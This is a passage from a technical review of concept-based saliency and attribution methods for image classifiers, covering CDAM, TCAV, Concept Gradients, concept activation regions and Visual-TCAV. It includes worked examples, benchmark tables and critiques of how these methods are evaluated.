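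In another photograph, the vector for African elephants highlighted most of an elephant's body but gave part of the trunk negative scores, while the zebra vector gave that part positive scores. Brocki and colleagues suggest that the network mistakes the trunk's wrinkles for stripes. This is plausible, but the zebra vector could also reflect other things the 30 zebras share, such as legs, manes and dry grass. Applying a vector for stripes alone to the same elephant would test their explanation better.

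The stripes vector came from ten pictures of stripes collected outside ImageNet, and the tails vector came from ten pictures of various animals. In a photograph of a zebra and a cheetah, the stripes map highlighted the zebra's body but not the cheetah's. The cheetah serves as a control, since a vector that represented animal bodies in general would have highlighted both. The tails map tended to highlight the cheetah's tail. The ten tail pictures also showed rear ends and legs, so the vector may represent the back half of an animal.

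Each of these maps has its own colour scale, so the strength of the orange can't be compared across photographs. The concept vectors are also plain means, but the control map described earlier works here too, because $S_i$ is linear in the concept vector.

When labels exist for a concept, a trained output can replace the average. Brocki and colleagues trained a transformer to predict eight properties of lung nodules from 854 crops of CT scans, and computed a CDAM for each output. For "margin", the patches at the edge of the nodule were positive and those in its interior were negative. For "spiculation", or needle-like structures on the margin, the map mostly highlighted the spicules. An ordinary attention map highlights the nodule regardless of the property being examined. This approach requires annotations for every property, whereas a concept vector needs only a few pictures.

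### Benchmarks with class targets

Brocki and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs containing objects of more than one class. They trained a linear classifier on the [CLS] output, with the rest of the network frozen, and compared CDAM with other methods in several ways.

The fidelity test extends the deletion test described earlier. It alters the pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the most important and one with the least important, and measures the area between the two curves of the class score. A good map gives a large area. The box sensitivity test alters random squares, 100 of each size, and measures the correlation between the change in the class score and the total importance of the pixels in the square.

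The class discrimination test repeats the fidelity test with a map for the wrong object. In a picture of a fish and a dog, for example, it measures how well the dog map predicts the fish score and subtracts this from the result for the fish map. A method that gives the same map for both objects gets zero. Higher is better in every column of the table.

| Method | Fidelity, several objects | Box sensitivity, several objects | Class discrimination | Fidelity, random ImageNet images |
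|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAM | 632 | 12.2 | 739 | 623 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 13.0 | 708 | 753 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 12.4 | 823 | 890 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 10.0 | 293 | 957 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 8.6 | 681 | 733 |
| Integrated Gradients | 574 | 7.6 | 540 | 644 |
| Attention map | 393 | 4.8 | 0 | 771 |

Smooth CDAM had the highest fidelity on images with several objects, scoring 827 against 643 for both relevance propagation and Grad-CAM. Plain CDAM scored slightly lower than these two, at 632, but it discriminated between classes better than both, scoring 739 against 681 for Grad-CAM and 293 for relevance propagation.

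Subtracting the class discrimination scores from the fidelity scores gives the fidelity of the wrong map. For relevance propagation this is 350, more than half the right map's score, so its maps for two objects in a picture must be fairly similar. For plain CDAM it is −107, so the wrong map ranks the pixels partly in reverse, which makes sense if evidence for the dog counts against the fish.

On 1,000 random ImageNet images, relevance propagation had the highest fidelity, 957 against 890 for Smooth CDAM. Plain CDAM did worse than the attention map, which has no target. Many ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that outlines that object can do well without any information about the class.

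In the fidelity test, plain CDAM was good at finding pixels that don't matter but less good at ranking those that do. When the least important pixels were altered first, the score stayed higher with plain CDAM than with the attention map (an area of 1,423 against 1,352). When the most important pixels were altered first, the score fell more slowly with plain CDAM (801 against 580, where lower is better). Brocki and colleagues put less weight on the second result, because altering pixels can disrupt a network even if they contained no evidence for the class.

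CDAM also produces sparse maps. On average, 88% of their pixels scored less than 5% of the maximum, compared with 56% for attention maps and 48% for relevance propagation. Sparsity makes the maps easy to read but isn't evidence that they are faithful, since Input × Gradient was just as sparse and had a fidelity of only 439.

All of these tests use class targets. They are partly relevant to CDAM's concept maps, because the calculation is the same except that the mean [CLS] output replaces the class weights. But they don't test whether the average of ten striped pictures represents stripes. The evidence for that comes from the examples above, which Brocki and colleagues chose and judged by eye.

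### The many versions of Grad-CAM

The comparison with Grad-CAM is also complicated because a transformer has no feature maps, and there are many ways to replace them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates, which are the normalised tokens before attention, the attention weights, the output of each head, and three later stages of the layer. Grad-CAM's weights can come from either the gradient at [CLS] or the average gradient over the patches. A network with 12 layers therefore allows 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 maps for the same photograph and class, before further choices such as how to combine the heads.

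Wall and colleagues computed these maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, where some were nearly blank.

The maps are blank because the classifier reads only the [CLS] output. After the last attention step, changes to the patch tokens cannot affect the score, so the gradient at the patches is zero, and so is any map weighted by it. CDAM uses the input of the last attention layer, which is the last point where patch tokens can still affect the score.

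Grad-CAM at the same point gives a different map from CDAM because it averages the gradient over all patches and applies the same weights to each token. The averaging removes the factor $A_i$, so a patch that [CLS] hardly attends to can score high because its token resembles those of attended patches.

With a concept target, Grad-CAM can show which patches resemble the concept instead of which patches influence the concept score. This happens if the user takes the output of the last layer as the feature map and the gradient at [CLS] as the weights. The gradient of $\bar h_+\cdot h(x)$ with respect to $h(x)$ is $\bar h_+$, so the score of patch $i$ is the dot product between its output token and the concept vector, with negative values set to zero. The map might well highlight the fence, even though the output tokens of the patches have no effect on the concept score. A paper could use the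 caption "Grad-CAM for stripes" for either kind of map.

Few papers give enough detail to tell such maps apart. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers or models built on them:

| What the paper offered in support of its version | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified its own adaptation or relied explicitly on an earlier one | 26 |
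| Cited a suitable adaptation without stating that it was used | 18 |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 |
| Cited nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row used 13 different adaptations. The sample covers a few major venues and publicly accessible papers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In 135 of the 175 papers, the maps were only illustrations, which limits the damage. Another 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and Wall and colleagues warn that an experiment with "Grad-CAM" as a baseline tests only one version of the method. The same caveat applies to the scores of 643 and 681 above.

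Results for convolutional networks don't reliably show which version to choose for a transformer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 saliency methods on eight networks, including a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, and finds that their ranking changes with the architecture. No method is best on all five of the paper's measures. Some gradient methods and relatives of Grad-CAM are much less robust on transformers whose patches can all attend to one another. Brocki and colleagues tested only one network, so their ranking may also change on another.

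### Newer backbones

Every CDAM score contains the factor $A_i$, so the quality of the attention maps limits the quality of the CDAM maps. Brocki and colleagues noted a strong dependence when they tried CDAM on several other pre-trained networks. SWAG, a network trained to predict hashtags, gave coarser maps, partly because its patches are 16 pixels wide instead of 8.

In large vision transformers, a few patches, often in plain areas such as sky, have unusually long token vectors and attract a lot of attention. According to *DINO-QPM* (2026), Darcet and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the network stores information about the whole image in those tokens. If the token for an empty patch of sky contained information about a zebra elsewhere in the image, CDAM could correctly give that token a high stripes score, and the concept heatmap would show stripes in the sky.

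Darcet and colleagues address this by adding registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the network another place to store such information. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares attention maps from four kinds of training. The artefacts badly affected the maps of CLIP and DeiT III, a network trained with labels, while DINOv2, the successor of DINO, had a single suspicious patch in the example shown. Registers suppressed the artefacts and made the objects clearer. In CDAM, however, any evidence that [CLS] draws from the registers has no location, so it is missing from the heatmap. A user can also compute $S_i$ for the registers and report its size relative to the patches' scores.

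DINOv3, released in 2025, has registers from the start of training, according to *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025). *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes another problem, which is that patch outputs became more and more similar to [CLS] over long training and lost local information. DINOv3's developers introduced a technique called Gram anchoring to counter this. The problem affects concept maps because patches with identical tokens have identical keys and values, and so get the same CDAM score whatever the concept. A transformer's maps can therefore become less informative even as it gets better at classifying images.

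Brocki and colleagues used DINOv2 with registers for the lung nodules, and it predicted the eight properties somewhat better than DeiT, with a mean squared error of 0.35 against 0.41. The targets were again trained outputs. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) uses class targets in a system built on DINO networks. The system weights attention by the gradient of the predicted class, and its maps were most focused when this was done only in the last layer. All the methods tested highlighted a widened pancreatic duct, a secondary sign of pancreatic cancer. Replacing the class score with a concept score would be a small change to such a system. However, the maps were compared visually, and focused maps are not necessarily faithful.

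Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, used automatically extracted concepts to study why DINOv3 represents two pictures as similar. To find the concepts, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each representation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list. To measure the importance of a direction $v_k$ with weight $a_k$, they subtracted $a_kv_k$ from one picture's representation and recorded the fall in similarity, then did the same for the other picture and added the two results.

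Roberts and colleagues learned 1,500 directions from photographs of clothing. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important direction responded most strongly to patches with stripes, and a heatmap placed it on the striped fabric. They therefore named it the "stripe concept". Another important direction seemed to represent the contrast between garment and background, which a user comparing shirts would probably not have thought to ask about.

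In a linear regression predicting the similarity of new pairs of pictures, the importance scores explained 94% of the variance in cosine similarity, averaged over six networks, compared with 74% for pixel gradients. This supports the importance scores, but it doesn't test the heatmaps or the names. The method also gives users less control than CDAM. A user interested in stripes has to search the list for a direction that looks like stripes, and the list may not contain one.

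## How do concept targets differ from concept probing?

A user can compute a saliency map for stripes even if the network does not represent stripes. The usual way to check whether it does is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations of one layer while keeping the network fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure it without affecting it.

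A probe for stripes is the same kind of classifier that produces a concept activation vector (CAV), but the user measures how accurately it classifies new images instead of keeping its weights.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the ImageNet classes from successive layers of a ResNet-50. The error was 99% for the input pixels and fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% after the last block of layers. Later layers can't add information about the image, but they put it into a form that a linear classifier can use, which is what a probe measures. A probe with low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the layer has lost all information about stripes.

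High probe accuracy shows that a linear classifier can detect the concept from the layer's activations, but not that the network learned the concept during training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy for stripes should therefore also report the accuracy for an untrained copy of the network.

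A successful probe does not show whether the classifier uses the concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) with language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still read the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

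Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with. When the simplest model started from random vectors, accuracy for tense dropped from 83.7% to 60.1%, which was still above chance. The control was slightly imperfect, because the automatic tense labels agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time. But in a separate experiment with synthetic data, probes did considerably better than chance even on properties that were random noise with respect to the task. These were small language models, but image classifiers also often start from weights trained on another task, so they may encode concepts they don't need.

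Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, distinguishes questions about a model's structure from questions about its decisions. Experimenters can use a probe's accuracy to answer a question about structure, but to answer one about decisions they have to change the representation and observe the effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends this for features found by sparse autoencoders. Its tests check whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the matching behaviour, and whether the feature affects anything else. The same tests would suit a direction found by a probe.

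A concept saliency map adds location to the information a probe provides, but neither calculation includes the class score, so neither can show whether the classifier uses the concept to predict the class.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues bring in the class score with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Let $y_k(h)$ be the score for class $k$ that the later layers compute from the representation $h$, and let $v$ be a CAV of length one. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

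$$\mathrm{sens}_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{y_k(h(x)+\epsilon v)-y_k(h(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla y_k(h(x))\cdot v.$$

It is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } \mathrm{sens}_k(x)>0}{\text{number of images of class } k}.$$

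The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. If nine zebra photographs each have a sensitivity of 0.001 and the tenth has a sensitivity of −5, the score is 0.9, although the average sensitivity is about −0.5. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a concept activation vector (CAV), so TCAV includes a significance test. The CAV is typically trained 500 times, each time with a new random comparison set, and a TCAV score is computed for each run. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5, using half the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple testing. In one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected the concept.

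However, with 500 runs, the test can pass very weak effects. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their mean is $0.2/\sqrt{500}\approx 0.009$, so a mean of 0.53 is already significant. The test also cannot detect an unsuitable example set, because all runs use the same concept images.

### The results of 2018

In 2018, Kim and colleagues published their main results for two convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others revealed biases in the training data. "Female" was highly relevant to "apron". "Arms" mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, which fits an earlier finding that a network's generated picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

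"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" compares TCAV with a known answer, using four networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each relied on the picture, because a network that relied on captions would lose accuracy.

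For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge from saliency maps how much the picture and the caption mattered to a network. Each person completed six tasks about one network, covering three classes and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption on a ten-point scale, and stated their confidence. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

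This is good evidence that those maps, which had class scores as targets, were a poor guide to whether a network used the caption. But the participants did not see TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people would interpret those correctly. It also didn't test concept saliency maps. A map for the concept "caption" could highlight the caption in every network that represents text, even if the class score doesn't depend on the caption, so it wouldn't show whether the network used the caption to classify the image.

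Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as grade 2. This may be because, as TCAV showed, its grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

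### Two halves of the chain rule

The class score depends on the pixels through the representation, so the chain rule splits an ordinary gradient map for "zebra" into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ describes the layers between the image and the representation, and $\partial y_k/\partial h_j$ describes the layers between the representation and the class score. A concept saliency map and a TCAV sensitivity each keep one factor and put the concept vector in place of the other:

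$$\text{concept map: } \sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad\qquad \text{TCAV: } \sum_j \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_j}\,v_j.$$

The concept map has one value per pixel but does not depend on the layers after $h$, so replacing those layers with random ones would not change the map for stripes. TCAV includes the later layers but gives only one number per photograph, with no location.

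The earlier example shows why this matters. It has two striped patches, a furry one $(3,0,1)$ and another $(0,1,1)$, and the stripes vector is $v=(0,0,1)$. Suppose the class weights are $w=(2,0,0)$. The mean of the patches is $(1.5,0.5,1)$, so the class score is $2\times1.5=3$.

The network encodes stripes, because the third feature responds to them and a probe could read it. The concept map correctly locates them in both patches. But the class score's derivative along the stripes direction is

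$$w\cdot v = 2\times 0+0\times 0+0\times 1=0.$$

Erasing the third feature from both patches would lower the concept score from 1 to 0 but leave the class score at 3, because the class score depends only on fur.

Comparing the concept map with a class map would not reveal this. The furry patch contributes $\tfrac12\times2\times3=3$ to the class score and the other patch contributes nothing, so both maps highlight the furry patch, and a user might conclude that its stripes explain the class. Overlap shows only that the two kinds of evidence are in the same place. Linking a located concept to the decision requires a method that combines both factors.

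TCAV gets this example right only if the CAV is accurate. Suppose the random comparison images vary, so that some runs give $v=(0.1,0,1)$ and others $v=(-0.1,0,1)$. In this network the class score is linear in $h$, so its gradient is $w$ for every image, and each run gives a TCAV score of either 1 or 0. Over many runs the mean is close to 0.5, and the t-test correctly finds no relation. But if the striped examples are mostly furry animals, every run may give something like $v=(0.5,0,1)$. Then $w\cdot v=1$, so the sensitivity is positive for every image, the TCAV score is always 1, and the test wrongly indicates a dependence on stripes. If training gives the CAV a negative weight on fur just to cancel noise, the opposite error occurs.

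### Concept Gradients

TCAV assumes that a concept increases in the same direction everywhere in latent space. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. It represents the concept by a function $g(h)$, which may be a neural network, and measures how fast the class score changes as $g$ changes.

If $h$ were a single number, the chain rule would give the answer directly:

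$$\frac{dy}{dg}=\frac{dy}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dg}=\frac{y'(h)}{g'(h)}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, many different steps raise the concept by the same amount. A step could add stripes alone, or add stripes and also change the animal's shape. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest step that raises $g$ by one unit to first order, which is $\nabla g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$. The resulting change in the class score is the concept gradient:

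$$\mathrm{CG}(x)=\frac{\nabla g\cdot\nabla y_k}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}.$$

For a linear concept, $g(h)=v\cdot h$, the concept gradient is $v\cdot\nabla y_k/\lVert v\rVert^2$, the change in the class score per unit of concept. TCAV's sensitivity divides by $\lVert v\rVert$ instead, so it has the same sign but measures the change per unit of distance in latent space. This difference could change the ranking of concepts if some neurons had much larger activations than others. In experiments with trained networks, Bai and colleagues found that the choice of denominator had almost no effect.

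The concept function matters more. An earlier version of the work, *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022), uses an artificial task in which the concepts were sine functions of the inputs and the output was a weighted sum of the concepts, so the correct answers were the weights, 0.36 and 0.23. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and 0.035 for the best CAV.

For real images, Bai and colleagues obtain $g$ by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier to predict the concept. The 2023 experiments used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. They ranked the attributes by importance and measured how well the top 30 matched the attributes that human annotators had assigned, first for single images and then for whole species. Each cell in the table gives the result for CAVs, then for concept gradients.

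| Network | Accuracy in detecting attributes | Match for single images | Match for species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.709 / 0.791 | 0.556 / 0.612 | 0.619 / 0.790 |
| ResNet50 | 0.727 / 0.793 | 0.557 / 0.627 | 0.592 / 0.827 |
| VGG16 | 0.703 / 0.793 | 0.525 / 0.637 | 0.628 / 0.872 |

Concept gradients did better throughout, by 0.08 on average for single images and 0.22 for species. But the annotators recorded which attributes a bird has, not which ones the classifier uses. If a network ignored belly colour, a method that ranked belly colour highly would still get credit for it.

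A case study on heart attacks has the same weakness. The model predicted death from 112 measurements of each patient, with complications as the concepts. For chronic heart failure, which is often deadly, the average concept gradient was 3.27 and the average CAV sensitivity was −1.26, so concept gradients agreed better with the medical literature. For a ruptured heart muscle, which is usually fatal according to a cited study, the values were 1.62 and 6.52, so the CAV result seems at least as plausible. Neither comparison establishes what the model relied on.

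The results also depend on how the concept function $g$ was trained. In a test at the input layer of Inception v3, the match with the annotations was 0.872 when $g$ started from the bird classifier's weights, 0.577 when it started from general ImageNet weights, and 0.535 when $g$ was a ResNet50. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two gradients align only if $g$ uses the input in much the same way as the classifier. A low concept gradient may therefore mean only that the concept function relies on different features from the classifier.

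Unlike a simple mean, Concept Gradients can represent a concept whose direction changes from place to place, and $g$ could also serve as the target of a saliency map. Bai and colleagues name as a limitation that the method requires training a second network with enough labelled images to keep it from overfitting, and ten or thirty pictures of stripes would hardly be enough.

### Concept activation regions

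A concept may also have no single direction because its examples form separate clusters. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The classifier has to separate the four animals, but it doesn't have to put the two striped ones on the same side of a hyperplane.

They therefore measure whether a representation is closer to the striped examples or to the comparison images. A kernel $\kappa(h,h')$ measures the closeness of two representations, and the concept density is

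$$\rho(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa\big(h,h(x_i)\big)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\kappa\big(h,h(x'_j)\big),$$

where $x_i$ are the examples and $x'_j$ the comparison images. If the kernel is the dot product, this becomes $h\cdot(\bar h_+-\bar h_-)$, which is the concept score based on the difference of means. Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly use a Gaussian kernel, $\kappa(h,h')=\exp(-\gamma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical representations and falls quickly with distance.

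Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The mean of the striped animals and the mean of the plain ones are both (0, 0), so their difference is zero and the concept score is zero for every photograph. With a Gaussian kernel and $\gamma=1$, the density is about

$$\tfrac12\,(1+e^{-8})-\tfrac12\,(e^{-4}+e^{-4})\approx 0.48$$

for tigers and zebras, and −0.48 for lions and cows. The density identifies stripes where the difference of means fails completely.

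For a heatmap, the density is the explanation target. Plain gradients would work less well here than Integrated Gradients, because the density is nearly flat at the centre of a cluster and far from all the examples, where a Gaussian kernel is close to zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar had this problem when they first kept only the examples closest to the boundary, and pixel scores often vanished. They then used all the examples and tuned $\gamma$ for each concept.

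The maps were tested on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. The concept maps correlated only weakly with ordinary class maps, with correlations below 0.25 in absolute value. For digits, the maps for "loop" and "curvature" had a correlation of 0.71. For birds, the correlation between "striped back" and "solid back" was −0.86. The negative value partly follows from the definition, since the examples of one concept can be comparison images for the other, and swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the density. These results show that the maps differ between concepts in a sensible way, but they don't test whether the highlighted pixels determine the density.

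For whole classes, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel, which divides latent space into a concept activation region (CAR) and the rest. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose representations fall inside the region. They compared it with the share of the class's images that had the concept according to annotators:

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
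|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how many images in the class have the concept. TCAV was designed to measure influence on the class score, and a feature can be common in a class without affecting that score. In the two-patch network, if every image of the class had stripes, the TCAR score could be 1 even though the class score did not depend on them. Bai and colleagues raise a related objection, that a method that uses only the concept function's output may explain spurious correlations.

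An appendix to *Concept Activation Regions* describes a way to include the class score. The gradient of the density, $\nabla\rho$, acts as a concept vector that varies from point to point, and its dot product with $\nabla y_k$ gives a sensitivity like TCAV's. The experiments above do not use this sensitivity.

The prostate cancer example in the paper shows how easily a concept that a network encodes can be mistaken for one it learned in training. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict which patients would die of the disease and found that classifiers could predict a standard medical grade from its last hidden layer with 90 to 100% accuracy. They concluded that the network had implicitly discovered the grades. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so an untrained network might also encode it. Repeating the test on an untrained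 network would show how much of the accuracy is due to training.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 examples and 200 comparison images per concept for the digits, heartbeats and birds, far more than the ten pictures of stripes used with the vision transformer. On the digits, accuracy levelled off beyond about 200. These experiments compared the method with a trained linear classifier, as did those for Concept Gradients, so they don't measure the gain over a difference of means. When pictures are scarce and the clusters are obvious, a user could instead compute a separate mean for each cluster, such as vertical and horizontal stripes, and make a map for each.

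### The methods side by side

| Method | Question answered | Data required | Does the class score enter? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a linear classifier read the concept from this layer? | Images with and without the concept, including new ones for testing | No | Accuracy |
| Concept saliency map | Which parts of this image affect the concept score? | Often 10 to 60 examples, preferably with a comparison set | No | Heatmap |
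| TCAV | Does a small step towards the concept raise the class score? | As few as 30 examples, many random images, images of the class | Yes | Share of the class's images |
| Concept Gradients | How fast does the class score change with the concept? | Enough labelled images to fine-tune a network | Yes | Number per image or class |
| CAR saliency map | Which parts of this image affect the concept density? | About 200 examples and 200 comparison images | No | Heatmap |
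| TCAR | How many of the class's images lie in the concept region? | The same, plus images of the class | No, only the class labels | Share of the class's images |

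## Which methods link a located concept to the classifier's decision?

To link the stripes in a photograph to the label "zebra", a method must produce both a map of where the stripes are and a number for how much they contribute to the zebra score. A concept saliency map provides only the location, and TCAV provides only a number for a whole class. Four methods published between 2023 and 2026 provide both, and they differ mainly in who chooses the concepts.

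### Attributing the class score to a chosen concept

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start from a concept the user has chosen and work at one layer of a convolutional network:

1. They compute the difference of means between the example set and the comparison set and average it over all positions. The resulting concept vector $p$ has one weight per feature map.
2. They multiply the activations $a_{ij}$ at each cell by these weights, which gives the concept map $M_{ij} = \max(0,\; p\cdot a_{ij})$.
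3. They apply Integrated Gradients to the class score, but start from the layer's activations instead of the pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline. Every activation gets a share of the class score. They keep the positive shares and rescale them to add up to 1 for the class whose score rose most above the baseline, and to proportionally less for other classes.
4. They add up the shares that belong to the concept:

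$$\text{attribution} = \sum_{i,j} \hat M_{ij}\,(\hat p\cdot r_{ij}).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the list of shares at cell $(i,j)$, $\hat M$ is the concept map on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat p$ holds the positive weights of $p$, scaled so that the largest is 1. An activation counts towards the concept if it lies where the concept is and in a feature map that responds to it.

In the last layer before average pooling, the concept map in step 2 is the same as the Grad-CAM map of a dot-product target, up to a constant factor. This also holds in an earlier layer if the concept score is computed from that layer's own pooled activations.

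Steps 3 and 4 link the concept to the decision, as the example with two striped patches shows. The patches were $(3,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, the stripes vector was $(0,0,1)$ and the class weights were $(2,0,0)$, so the class score of 3 depended only on fur. The concept map marks both patches. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to the first feature of the furry patch. The stripes vector has a weight of zero on that feature, so the attribution of stripes is correctly zero.

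The contaminated vector from mostly furry examples, $(0.5, 0, 1)$, still produces a misleading attribution because half of the furry patch's share counts as stripes. With $\hat M = 1$ at that patch, stripes receive an attribution of 0.5 even though the class score doesn't depend on them.

The number also cannot show that a concept counts against a class, because step 3 discards negative shares. Its size depends partly on how evenly the vector's weights are spread. Since the largest weight is always 1, a vector with similar weights on many feature maps receives more of the class score than one concentrated on a few. The attributions of different concepts can overlap, so adding those of "car" and "wheel" would count some of the evidence twice.

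### A scale that can show absence

Rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum makes every photograph appear to contain the concept. De Santis and colleagues avoid this by using the example and comparison images to set the ends of the scale. They summarise each image's concept map by its contraharmonic mean, $\sum M_{ij}^2/\sum M_{ij}$, which emphasises high values. For a map with one cell at 4 and three at 0, the ordinary mean is 1 and the contraharmonic mean is 4. The median of these contraharmonic means over the comparison images becomes 0 on the scale, and the median over the example images becomes 1.

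They compared this fixed scale with per-image rescaling on a network that had learned to recognise a letter C printed on pictures. On pictures without the letter, the map for "C" averaged 0.003 with the fixed scale and 0.44 with per-image rescaling. When the letter was present, both versions located it about equally well, so anyone who makes concept saliency maps from a few examples could adopt the fixed scale with little loss.

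### Tags with a known answer

To test the attributions, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added tags to the training pictures, each a letter in a coloured square (C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras). Tags appeared on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pictures, depending on the network. They tested every network on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag, such as cucumbers with a T. A network relies on the object if it still recognises these cucumbers, and on the tag if it classifies them as taxis.

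As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy fell fastest for cucumbers, and the attributions of "cucumber" and "T" closely followed this change. TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in every network trained with tags, so they did not show whether the object or the tag mattered more.

The network that was trained only on tagged pictures classified any picture without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag an attribution of nearly zero, although someone who knew only how the training data was made would have expected a high one.

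De Santis and colleagues also showed explanations of 60 pictures to GPT-5, a language model that accepts images, and asked whether the object or the tag mattered more. They used the networks trained with no tags and with tags on every picture. GPT-5 answered correctly 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with Integrated Gradients. The comparison gives Visual-TCAV an advantage because its explanations include each concept's attribution, while GPT-5 had to infer the answer from a heatmap for the other two methods. "Can't tell" counted as wrong, and GPT-5 gave that answer for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps. When it chose between the object and the tag on those maps, it was right about 84% of the time.

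Nobody knows the true contribution of each concept in large networks trained on ImageNet, but some results are still informative. For example, when one network labelled an ox "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

The method needs few examples. Using 30 images instead of 120 for "striped", or instead of 75 for "steeple", changed the attribution by less than 0.01 on average. Adding 30 random images to 30 examples also made little difference, and a short calculation explains why. If half of the example set is random, its mean tends to $(\mu_+ + \mu_-)/2$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the true means of the concept images and the random images. Subtracting $\mu_-$ leaves

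$$\tfrac12(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

which is half as long as before but points the same way, and scaling the largest weight to 1 cancels the change in length. A few stray pictures are therefore fairly harmless, unlike a background that all the examples share.

### Finding concepts by factorising activations

Visual-TCAV can reveal the role of spots only if someone thinks of testing for spots. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, extract the concepts from the network's activations instead. They collect images that the network assigns to a class, including wrongly classified ones, and cut them into crops. The pooled activations of the crops form the rows of a matrix $A$, which they approximate as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

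$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

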